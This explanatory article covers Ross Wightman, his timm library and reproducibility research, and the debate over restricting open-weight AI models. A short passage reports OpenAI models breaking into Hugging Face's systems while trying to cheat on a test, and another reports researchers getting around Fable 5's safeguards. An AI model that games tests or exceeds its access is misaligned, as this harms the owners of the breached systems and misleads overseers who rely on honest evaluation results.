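# Ross Wightman on open-weight AI models and restrictions on their release

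## Who Ross Wightman is and what he has said about open AI

Ross Wightman is a software engineer in Vancouver who works on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. He created timm (short for PyTorch Image Models), a free and widely used library of image-recognition models. He posts on X as @wightmanr to about 24,000 followers, mostly about that work. In a three-sentence post on 30 October 2023, he also addressed whether governments should, for the sake of safety, restrict AI that anyone can download and run. He argued against shutting such AI down, saying that losing openness would be the greater danger to safety in the long run.

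### From firmware to timm

Wightman says on X that he used to be head of software and firmware engineering at a Canadian "unicorn" (a start-up worth more than a billion dollars), which he does not name. In a post of 23 October 2020, he recalled that timm began as a jumble of models he was using for Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions. The library had just reached 5,000 stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to bookmark projects they like. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open software, has since counted 35,139.

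PyPI's *PyTorch Image Models*, the library's page on the main index of Python software, describes a collection of model designs, trained models and the scripts for training and testing them. One aim is to let users reproduce training results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that the field uses as a benchmark. Much of what timm contains was developed elsewhere. Its release notes for 2026 add the image-processing parts of Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4, which the library can include because those companies published them. So Wightman has a practical interest in open releases, whoever employs him.

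On 22 June 2022 he announced that he had joined Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing AI models and depends on people having models to share. Timm officially moved there on 20 February 2023, when he wrote that it had close to 1,000 trained models. He has since left Hugging Face. According to its release notes, the timm version of 23 March 2026 was the first since his departure, but the notes don't include a reason for it. He has continued to release new versions, most recently on 3 November 2026. In his profile, he now writes that he builds AI systems or invests in start-ups that do it better.

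There is decent evidence that Wightman's attachment to open source predates his job at Hugging Face, which counts against attributing the opinion in his 2023 post to his employment there. *Meet Ross Wightman, a prolific contributor to the AI/ML open source movement* (2022), a 36-minute interview with the roboticist Pieter Abbeel on The Robot Brains Podcast, was released on 16 February of that year, four months before he joined. The programme's description has him discussing his "belief in open-source" and citing Kaggle, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes language models. It also says he was then working full time, as an independent researcher, on models that anyone could use for free. The description is in the producers' words and doesn't mention regulation, so it doesn't show what he would have thought in early 2022 about a law on AI models.

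### Open and closed models

The AI models in dispute consist mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well, and afterwards they determine what the model does. Anyone with a copy of the weights, a program to apply them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without further help from the people who made it.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. SiliconANGLE gives Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of Mistral and DeepSeek as examples. Users can also fine-tune such a model, training it further to change its behaviour or fit it to a task. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers use the model through a chat service or an API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The developer can log those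 requests, refuse some of them, raise the price or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy that someone has already downloaded. In the policy argument, one side values this because it makes users independent of the developer, while the other objects that a mistaken release can't be reversed.

"Open source" has a less settled meaning. In ordinary software it means that the human-readable code is public, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. In AI, people often use it loosely for any open-weight model. Strictly, it covers only models released with the code and training-data information another team would need to rebuild them. Llama is open source only in the loose sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, did not publish one for AI until October 2024, a year after Wightman's post. He wrote "open source AI" without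 saying which sense he meant. His own library, with its training scripts and permissive licence, is closer to the strict sense than Llama is, but the debate in Washington and Sacramento has mostly been about weights.

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay from the research company Answer.AI, distinguishes releasing a model, which means making its weights and code available, from deploying it, which means putting it to use, for instance inside a product. Laws often blur this distinction. A government could regulate how a hospital uses a diagnostic model without restricting the model's publication. A release restriction is any rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on publishing the weights.

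### The post of 30 October 2023

Wightman began his post, "Open source AI must not be shut down in the name of safety." He called open source AI a critical counterweight to the growing dominance of AI in "walled gardens" behind closed APIs, and predicted that the loss of openness and transparency would be a much bigger threat to AI safety over the long term. The post drew about 50,000 views, fewer than half as many as his April 2025 post about a bug in two lines of PyTorch code.

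The three sentences make three different claims, and a reader can accept one while rejecting another.

The first sentence demands that governments or others not shut down open source AI. Read literally, it rules out very little, since few laws would end open source AI outright. If a law made developers test a powerful model for help with biological weapons and wait a month before publishing it, open releases would continue more slowly, and the sentence doesn't settle whether Wightman would object. A law that made developers pay for any harm that anyone did with a downloaded copy would ban nothing, yet it could stop companies from publishing large models at all. Whether that counts as shutting down open source AI depends on how one reads the verb in Wightman's short post.

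The second claim is about market power, and evidence can bear on it. Open models could weaken a closed developer's hold on its customers by letting them threaten to leave. A firm that builds its product on a closed API must accept the developer's prices, usage rules and model retirement dates, but it could switch to a model it can download. This requires open models that are good enough for the job and somebody willing to keep paying to train them.

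In his third claim, Wightman predicts a bigger threat but does not say what it is bigger than. The first sentence suggests he means the dangers people cite when they want open models shut down, such as criminals fine-tuning away a model's safeguards. Weighing those dangers fairly requires considering marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. Wightman does not try to estimate that risk in the post.

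It also links openness to transparency, but a developer can offer one without the other. A closed developer can let outside auditors examine its model or publish its test results, while an open-weight developer can release the weights and say nothing about the data. A critic could therefore agree that secrecy is dangerous and still want the most capable weights kept private, with inspectors inside the company. The natural reply is that inspectors see what the company agrees to show them, whereas anyone can study published weights, so much of the disagreement is about how far to trust the inspectors.

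Of the three claims, the forecast gives the demand its strongest support. If it is right, safety itself is a reason to keep AI open, whatever the effect on competition. The claim about market power is weaker by itself, because someone who thinks open weights could help a terrorist kill thousands of people will accept a good deal of market concentration to prevent that. The second claim might also support the third, if concentration is what hides AI from outside scrutiny. Together they would make a stronger argument than either does alone, though Wightman does not state the connection.

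### The week of the post

On the day Wightman posted, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. It required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, a comparison by the law firm Fenwick, treats this as a threshold for future frontier models. It gives the EU AI Act's threshold as a tenth of that, which is low enough to include current frontier models.

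The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on the risks and benefits of models whose weights are widely available, and to report back to the president with recommendations. It did not forbid anyone to publish weights. During the consultation, Mozilla (2024) publicised a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology that urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models. The department's report, in July 2024, recommended gathering evidence about future risks and proposed no immediate restrictions. The next president rescinded the order within days of taking office in January 2025, as Heavybit's *Regulation & Copyrights* recounts.

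The order therefore called for a consultation on open weights and postponed any decision about them. An opponent of restrictions could still have seen the consultation as a first step towards them. But the text of Wightman's post does not show that he was replying to the order, since it names no law, government or company. He attached an image that might have made his target clear, but what it showed is unknown. He may also have been responding to Britain's AI Safety Summit, which was due to open two days later, or to the existing debate in the field about open models.

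Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out the next day and makes a similar case at greater length. It calls openness "an antidote, not a poison", and argues that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, while rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition. Unlike Wightman's post, it concedes that openly available models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them, but it adds that the same is true of proprietary technology. It also acknowledges that its signatories disagree about how developers should manage and release open source AI. This leaves room for some conditions on release, which Wightman's post doesn't address.

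The statement gathered 1,821 signatures. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed it, as did the security expert Bruce Schneier and two of Wightman's colleagues at Hugging Face, Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite. Wightman is not among the 82 people Mozilla lists first, and it is unclear whether his name appears further down, so he can't be counted as a signatory or as someone who declined to sign.

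### The rest of the record

Wightman's October 2023 post is the only one about AI policy among the 14 that X displays to visitors who are not logged in. The closest to another policy comment is a March 2025 reply about the cost of making aluminium in the United States. His account holds 5,223 posts, so he may well have written more about AI policy. But no post by him has surfaced on the licensing of models, the EU's AI Act or the July 2026 industry letter on open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies used that letter to urge Washington not to restrict such models.

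The same goes for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that came closer than Biden's order to the kind of law Wightman had warned about. According to Fenwick, it would have required developers of the largest models to guard against unsafe modifications after training and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which is hard to guarantee once other people have copies of the weights. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, on 8 August 2024. They supported the goal of responsible development and asked for changes so that the bill would not harm the open source community. The legislature passed the bill later that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Wightman worked for Hugging Face at the time, but the letter gives the company's position, not necessarily his.

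AINews, a newsletter that summarizes discussion among AI researchers, tagged Wightman in an August 2026 issue that covered both an argument over EU rules on watermarking AI-written text and a new open model from Nvidia. The tag doesn't show which of the two he had commented on or what he thought.

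## How his own work bears on the case for open research

Wightman's 2023 post does not mention research. A familiar argument for open AI is that other people can check a result only if they can repeat it, but readers have to infer Wightman's version of that argument from his work. The producers' description of his interview on The Robot Brains Podcast presents him as an essentially self-taught outsider who could contribute because AI researchers publish their papers and code.

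The closest written version of this argument under Wightman's name is in a 2022 paper by Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, including Wightman, about an open collection of pictures and captions. *LAION-5B* complains that companies had kept first their training data and then their models private. This had concentrated research in a few industrial labs, the paper argues, limiting transparency and slowing progress. Wightman posted a similar argument a year later, although he shares the paper's wording with 15 co-authors.

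### What timm does

Research teams tend to publish the code for image models in their own style, so comparing ten models can mean learning ten programs. Timm gives them all the same interface. The user names a model, and the library builds it and fetches trained weights if there are any. The same few commands replace any model's last layer, which assigns the labels, so a model trained on ImageNet's everyday categories can learn to sort crop diseases instead.

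In February 2020 Wightman posted test results for 164 models on ImageNet and several of its variants. Because he tested them all the same way, the comparison is fairer than one pieced together from separate papers. He also publishes the settings behind many of his own models. For example, Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* lists the training recipe and image size alongside the weights. Because the code is public, strangers can also correct it. The August 2026 notes on PyPI mention fixes for many small bugs that AI agents had found.

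On his GitHub sponsorship page in 2021, Wightman wrote that he had adapted some weights from other organisations and trained many himself, and that recent models had needed thousands of hours on GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. But several of the weights in timm, the library he maintains, were trained on private Facebook and Google datasets that he can't access. Anyone can run or fine-tune those models, but neither Wightman nor anyone else outside the two companies can retrain them from scratch.

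### An old design with a new recipe

The clearest research result from timm concerns ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million weights whose design dates from 2015. For years, researchers tried to show that their new designs were better by beating ResNet-50. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) examined how much of the advantage came from the designs themselves. Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou worked at Facebook AI, while Wightman was independent.

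"ResNet Strikes Back" expresses accuracy as f(A, T, N), where A is the architecture, T the training recipe and N the measurement noise. A paper about a new architecture often changes A and T together, because researchers train their own model with current methods but copy the ResNet-50 score from an older publication. Readers then attribute the whole difference to the architecture.

To isolate the effect of the training procedure, Wightman and his two colleagues kept the ResNet-50 design unchanged and used no data beyond ImageNet. PyTorch's supplied weights for ResNet-50 ranked the correct label first on 76.1% of test images. The new recipes mostly combine methods that others had published since 2015. Two of these methods blend training images, either by overlaying one on another or by pasting in a patch. The usual scoring method treats such a blend as, say, 60% cat and 40% dog. Wightman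 and his colleagues instead trained the model to mark both labels as present.

| Recipe | Passes through the training data | Time on four V100 GPUs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's earlier weights | 90 | not given | 76.1% |
| A3 | 100 | 15 hours | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | 55 hours | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 110 hours | 80.4% |

Longer training explains only part of this improvement, since A3 gained two points with only ten extra passes through the training data, and on smaller images. ResNet-152, a much deeper version of the same design, scored 78.3% with the old training. Its extra depth added 2.2 points, about half the 4.3 points gained from the best recipe.

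Luck doesn't explain the four-point gain either. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. Wightman and colleagues ran the A2 recipe 100 times. The scores averaged 79.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, and ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%. A four-point gain is far larger than that spread, but a paper that reports a gain of 0.2 points from a single run may be reporting noise. They note that their own reference run scored 0.13 points above the average.

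They then compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a newer design of about the same size. ResNet-50 scored higher under the training recipe they had tuned for it, by 79.9% to 79.6%, and DeiT-S scored higher under the one they had tuned for DeiT-S, by 80.4% to 79.2%. So giving both models the same recipe doesn't make the comparison fair, because the choice of recipe can decide which model wins. DeiT-S leads by half a point when each model uses its better recipe, but it would have seemed to lead by more than four points against ResNet-50's old score of 76.1%.

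The fix is to tune the training recipe separately for each design, which takes a lot of computing. In October 2026 Wightman added a script to timm that searches over training settings automatically, but the runs still cost money.

The paper reports limits to this result. A1 made some other designs worse. ViT-B, a larger relative of DeiT-S, fell from 81.8% to 80.4%. Much of the gain also disappeared when the team fine-tuned ResNet-50 for other tasks. The old and new weights both scored 97.9% on a set of flower photographs, and the new ones led by 0.2 points at identifying car models. Someone who only wants a flower classifier would hardly notice the improvement, which matters more to people deciding which designs to pursue.

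### EfficientDet on four gaming cards

EfficientDet is a Google model that finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them. On 14 June 2020, Wightman announced that he had reproduced the training results for its two smallest versions, D0 and D1, from scratch on two to four "modest GPUs". He knew of no other reimplementation that had achieved this.

According to PyPI's *EfficientDet for PyTorch*, his best runs used four GTX 1080 Ti gaming cards and scored 33.6 for D0 and 39.4 for D1 on a standard 100-point measure of detection accuracy. Google's own figures were 34.3 and 40.2. NVIDIA got about 34.2 for D0 in one of its runs on 32 data-centre GPUs, roughly half a point more than he got on much cheaper hardware.

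He also converted Google's weights to run in his code, where they scored 34.2 and 40.1. The conversion shows that his code runs the model correctly. The retraining shows that Google had published nearly enough for an outsider to reproduce the model. Either can be useful to others. According to a 2026 model card on Hugging Face, the open project LibreYOLO distributes weights he converted, with their values unchanged.

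### Rebuilding CLIP

ImageNet and the pictures used for EfficientDet were available to any researcher. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was harder to reproduce because its training data was private. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a piece of text. Training brings the lists for a picture and its caption closer together and pushes the lists for mismatched pairs apart. To sort photographs, a user writes a short description of each category and picks the one whose list is closest to the photograph's. The model needs no labelled examples of the categories, so researchers call this zero-shot classification.

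OpenAI published CLIP's weights and the code to run them, but withheld the training code and the 400 million picture-caption pairs used to train it. Outsiders therefore couldn't find out how much of CLIP's success came from the data.

Wightman helped develop OpenCLIP, an open program for training such models. Its developers first checked the program by training a model on 15 million public pictures that OpenAI had used in one experiment and published a list of. PyPI's *OpenCLIP* reports that this model reached 32.7% on ImageNet, against 31.3% for OpenAI's.

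Next they needed data on OpenAI's scale. LAION, a non-profit group, collected pictures and their attached text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It then used one of OpenAI's released CLIP models to score how well each picture matched its text. Dropping the poor matches cut some 50 billion pictures to just under six billion. The open rebuild therefore depended on weights that OpenAI had chosen to publish, which is a good argument for publishing weights even when the data stays private.

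Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. Wightman, by then at Hugging Face, is one of six authors credited with equal first contributions. The team retrained OpenAI's largest design on 2.3 billion LAION image-text pairs, and it scored 75.2% on ImageNet, against 75.5% for the original. A bigger model reached 78.0%. The retrained design nearly matched the original's score but did not recreate CLIP, because the team used different data and more than five times as much of it. With 400 million pairs, the number OpenAI used, the same design had reached only 72.8%.

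The study's main purpose was to measure how error falls as training grows. It fits the formula E = βC^α, where E is the error, C is the computing used in training, β is a constant and α is a negative exponent that sets how fast the error falls. On ImageNet, α was −0.11 for the open models and −0.16 for OpenAI's, so ten times the computing would cut the error by about 22% for the open models and 31% for OpenAI's. The order reversed on finding the right picture for a caption, where the same increase would cut the error by about 17% for the open models and 11% for OpenAI's on one standard test.

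Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data caused the difference, because the designs were identical and the recipes nearly so. They could not confirm this because OpenAI's curve rested on three models, and the company kept its data private, so nobody outside it could train a fourth.

Even with every file, however, few independent researchers could have repeated the work, because it took so much computing power. Training the large model on 400 million pairs took 50,800 GPU-hours. The scaling study used up to 1,520 GPUs at a time, mostly on a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany and partly on machines from the company Stability AI.

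### Using weights and reproducing a model

The scores are now out of date, but people still use the tools. piwheels' *open-clip-torch* lists a new version of OpenCLIP dated 10 November 2026. DepScope's *open-clip-torch* counted about 750,000 downloads a week in February, although automated systems probably account for many of them.

Two projects from 2026 show what researchers can do with weights alone and what requires more. Hugging Face's *HyFL-CLIP* (2026) describes a model made by fine-tuning OpenCLIP's finished weights to handle long captions. The weights were enough for this. In *clip asymmetry*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained a grid of CLIP models from scratch on a public set of about 12 million pairs and found that a bigger text network can worsen zero-shot performance. They needed training code and data because they couldn't have learned this by fine-tuning a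 single finished model, whose networks have a fixed size.

A Hacker News commenter on *Open Weights isn't Open Training* compares open weights to a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can't readily trace back to its source. The comparison is fair for reproducing a model, but the commenter goes too far in adding that nobody can meaningfully extend one, since HyFL-CLIP does.

Wightman's record is an awkward fit for the policy argument because his best evidence for open research comes from public code and data, while the restrictions in dispute concern the weights of far larger models. By a rough calculation, recipe A1 used less than a millionth of the computation that triggered the reporting rules in Biden's order, and the large OpenCLIP model, at 50,800 GPU-hours, used less than a thousandth. Someone who wanted to restrict only the most powerful models could accept everything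 in these papers.

He can draw a better reply from his recent work. The companies behind the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models in timm publish the weights but not the full training data. Outsiders therefore can't rebuild these models, and if the weights also became private, outsiders would have only the access the companies sold them.

### The LAION-5B audit

Publishing the data also created a serious problem. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The dataset holds web addresses and captions rather than pictures, but anyone who had downloaded the pictures to train a model might have been storing illegal images.

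Wightman's place on the author list doesn't show that he selected any of this. Software assembled the dataset by fixed rules, and his other work with the group was on training models. Schuhmann and colleagues had tried to filter out illegal content, warned that automatic filters were far from perfect, advised people to use the dataset only for academic research, and invited outsiders to audit it.

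Thiel used the dataset's own scores for unsafe content to narrow the search, then compared the linked pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. He could not have done the same to OpenAI's 400 million pairs without the company's help. Private collections drawn from the web may contain similar material, and outsiders cannot check. In that respect the audit supports the case for openness.

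It came more than a year and a half after LAION released the dataset, though. LAION withdrew LAION-5B and its smaller predecessor, citing a policy of zero tolerance for illegal content, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of lists from child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Holders of the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete what was removed, but LAION can't make them do it. Fingerprint matching existed well before 2022, so LAION could have sought this help before the first release, and the dataset would have been just as open.

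## Whether open models limit the dominance of closed AI companies

Wightman's claim about market power depends on downloaded copies of open weights being impossible to recall. LAION could not recall copies of its dataset either, which was a problem in that case. Wightman did not explain how open AI acts as a counterweight to closed companies, but others have since explained most of it, and there is now a good deal of evidence to test the explanation against.

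### How open weights put pressure on closed companies

Once a developer publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence, any company with enough hardware can host the model, adapt it and set its own price for access. Hosts of the same model have to compete on price and service. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level on 16 August 2026, the first rise in the list price of an open model. A closed developer's customers would have to pay such an increase or switch models, while DeepSeek's customers could also look for another company running the same weights.

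Customers who stay with a closed company can also benefit from open models if they can credibly threaten to leave. Hugging Face's autumn report, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), compares Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. GLM-5.2 did better on a web design test and cost $4.40 per million output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), against $50 for Fable 5. Web design is a strength of open models, so the comparison favours them, but a firm that mainly wants web pages has little reason to pay eleven times as much for Fable 5.

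Customers can have reasons besides price to leave closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. Closed commercial models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse the logs of the attack, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Hugging Face instead used open models that it could run itself.

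### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Users of closed models can lose access because somebody else holds the weights, as happened in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, its most powerful model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

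The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models on the market could find the same vulnerabilities. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

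A business that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model for more than two weeks, though Anthropic's older models stayed available. Neither Anthropic nor the government could have switched off a model running on the business's own machines.

The government could still have affected the business in other ways, because holding a model's weights protects a user much less from their own government than from the developer. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open models but, Mozilla reports, decided against it. Users would have kept their copies under a ban, but American cloud companies would have stopped hosting the models and most firms would have stopped using them.

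### How far behind the open models are

The strength of a customer's threat to leave depends on how good the alternative model is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a composite index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

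Other measures give longer gaps. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks several on its page *Open-weight models*, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

| Measure | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Composite index, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
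| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between the last two rows is a reason to distrust the smaller numbers. Any developer can train on the questions in a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident. If open models fall further behind on questions developers haven't seen, their public scores probably overstate how well they would do on a customer's own work.

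The gap also varies by task. In September, Mozilla found that open models matched or beat closed ones at building websites, but Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, which corresponds to winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several facts in a million-token text, while DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. That difference would affect a law firm that wants a model to read its case files, but not an online shop that wants product descriptions.

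### Who uses open models

Chinese open models overtook American ones in use in the summer of 2025, and their lead has since grown, according to Lambert and Brand (2026). daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face from February 2025 to February 2026, and American ones 36.5%. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba's models passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Google's had 418 million in 2026 up to mid-August, and Meta's 227 million.

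These totals are a poor guide to competition with closed companies. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Someone who downloads a tiny model to sort email takes little business from OpenAI. Downloads can also understate the use of large models, because a host needs only one copy to serve thousands of customers.

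Figures on actual use are more informative. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models. Mozilla reported that eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 were open, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. People use OpenRouter to switch between models, so its figures probably overstate the open share elsewhere. 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June on Vercel, which hosts web applications.

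Mozilla also surveyed developers who work with AI models and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach finished products, and developers most often named the cost of infrastructure and computing as an obstacle. Most of these developers still use closed models, but they use open ones for part of the work, which limits what a closed company can charge for that part.

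### The letter of 24 July 2026

Much of the industry defended open weights in response to the possible ban on Chinese models. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes Wightman's point about market power at greater length. Its signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They also argue that open weights help customers avoid being locked in to one supplier and create more competition among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. In their view, keeping advanced AI behind a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

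The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defend distillation, training one model on another's outputs, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

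Benzinga's *Meta, Microsoft, Palantir, Nvidia and 21 Others Sign Letter* (2026) reported 25 signatories on the first day, including Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the total at 235 by 2 August. Amazon and SpaceX are on the later list, but Apple and Anthropic are not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate statement that opposed a ban but disputed some of the letter's claims about security.

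Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubted that anyone involved was acting mainly on principle. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and its biggest customers among the closed AI companies are trying to depend on it less. Replit sells software tools built on other companies' models and would like those models to be cheaper. OpenAI had reason to resist government control over releases because it had just had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6. Anthropic, on the other side, has an interest in limiting cheap competition. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios noted that abundant open models could reduce their profit margins.

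These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but the letter leaves out that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia are already among the most powerful sellers of the cloud services and chips that large open models need. If models became free, customers would depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI and might depend more on the companies that signed.

### Who pays, and whether they will continue

Volunteers can write open source software in their spare time. Training a large model also takes hardware and energy, as Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, and somebody has to pay for them. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind.

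Companies have funded the leading open releases for their own reasons. Alibaba makes the Qwen models and sells the cloud computing to run them. It has also backed Moonshot, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026). Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else, and tuned many of them to their own chips. Artzi suspects that Chinese state subsidies play a part but thinks outsiders probably can't work out how large it is. If Chinese developers have also trained on the outputs of American models, as US officials allege, then open models depend partly on unwilling support from the closed companies they are supposed to restrain.

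*Open Weight Durability* argues that open releases almost certainly don't pay for themselves, and predicts that a Chinese company whose models overtook Claude and GPT would keep its weights private. Meta has already behaved this way. It promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped releasing them when it seemed to be ahead.

The record since then is less bleak. Meta and Nvidia each released a new open model in the summer of 2026, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Nvidia sells chips, Amazon sells cloud computing and Meta is trying to catch up, so they are unlikely to all lose interest at once. But there are fewer independent sources of open models than the number of releases suggests, because most American open models with more than 100 billion weights from the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. If a few Chinese companies stopped publishing, or Beijing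 made them stop, the supply of large open models would shrink quickly. Existing copies would still run, but each new closed release would make them a weaker bargaining threat.

### Hardware, licences and missing data

Users of an open model still need hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, by Tunguz's count. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, several times the memory of any single GPU. Most users will therefore rent the model from a host. They will still depend on a supplier, but one they can replace without changing models. People who want to run a model on their own hardware have to accept a weaker one. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top of its index, and the best for a single GPU scored 23 below.

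Licences have become less of an obstacle. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma objected in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that the licence for Meta's Llama 3.2 shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited a list of uses. The user limit affected hardly any companies except Meta's largest rivals. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) that over 80% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion weights now have fairly permissive licences.

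Nobel and his co-authors also objected that outsiders could not turn Llama 2 into Llama 3 because Meta withheld the training data. This objection has held up better than their other one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with its data recipe. Users who want a fundamentally better model must still wait for the developer to release one or find another developer.

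### Everyday users and the frontier

Wightman's claim holds up well for small firms and ordinary users. They can get a capable model for a fraction of the price of the best closed one, and can keep using it even if the developer later withdraws it. In June 2026, days after the Fable 5 order, Kevin Xu and a co-author called open models "the only counterweight" for startups, schools and businesses looking for alternatives to Anthropic and OpenAI, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. "Only" is too strong, since Google's closed models also compete with theirs, but a closed rival can also raise its prices or withdraw its model. Researchers arguably gain the most. Artzi describes open models as a lifeline for academic work, including his own.

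The claim is much weaker for control of the most advanced AI. Raschka's 93 days run from the public release of a closed model, and companies may have had models that good in private for some time before. During that period they decide what the model will do and, with the government, who gets it first. Washington first restored Mythos 5 to what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes as a select group of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, and no open model gave everyone else an equivalent.

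How much a lead of a few months matters depends on what a company can do with it. If the company can only charge more for a while, open models will keep eroding its advantage, and Artzi thinks the closed companies' valuations will be hard to justify unless they soon build AI that rapidly improves itself. In that case, a three-month lead could grow instead of shrinking, and publishing weights that are a few months old would do little to limit the leading company.

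## Whether restricting open releases makes AI safer

Wightman's other two claims are that open source AI must not be shut down in the name of safety, and that losing openness would be the greater threat in the long run. A restriction prevents some harm, such as attacks by people who would otherwise have downloaded a dangerous model, but it also causes some by leaving fewer outsiders able to examine AI and fewer companies in control of it. Whether it prevents more harm than it causes depends on the restriction.

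### Four kinds of restriction

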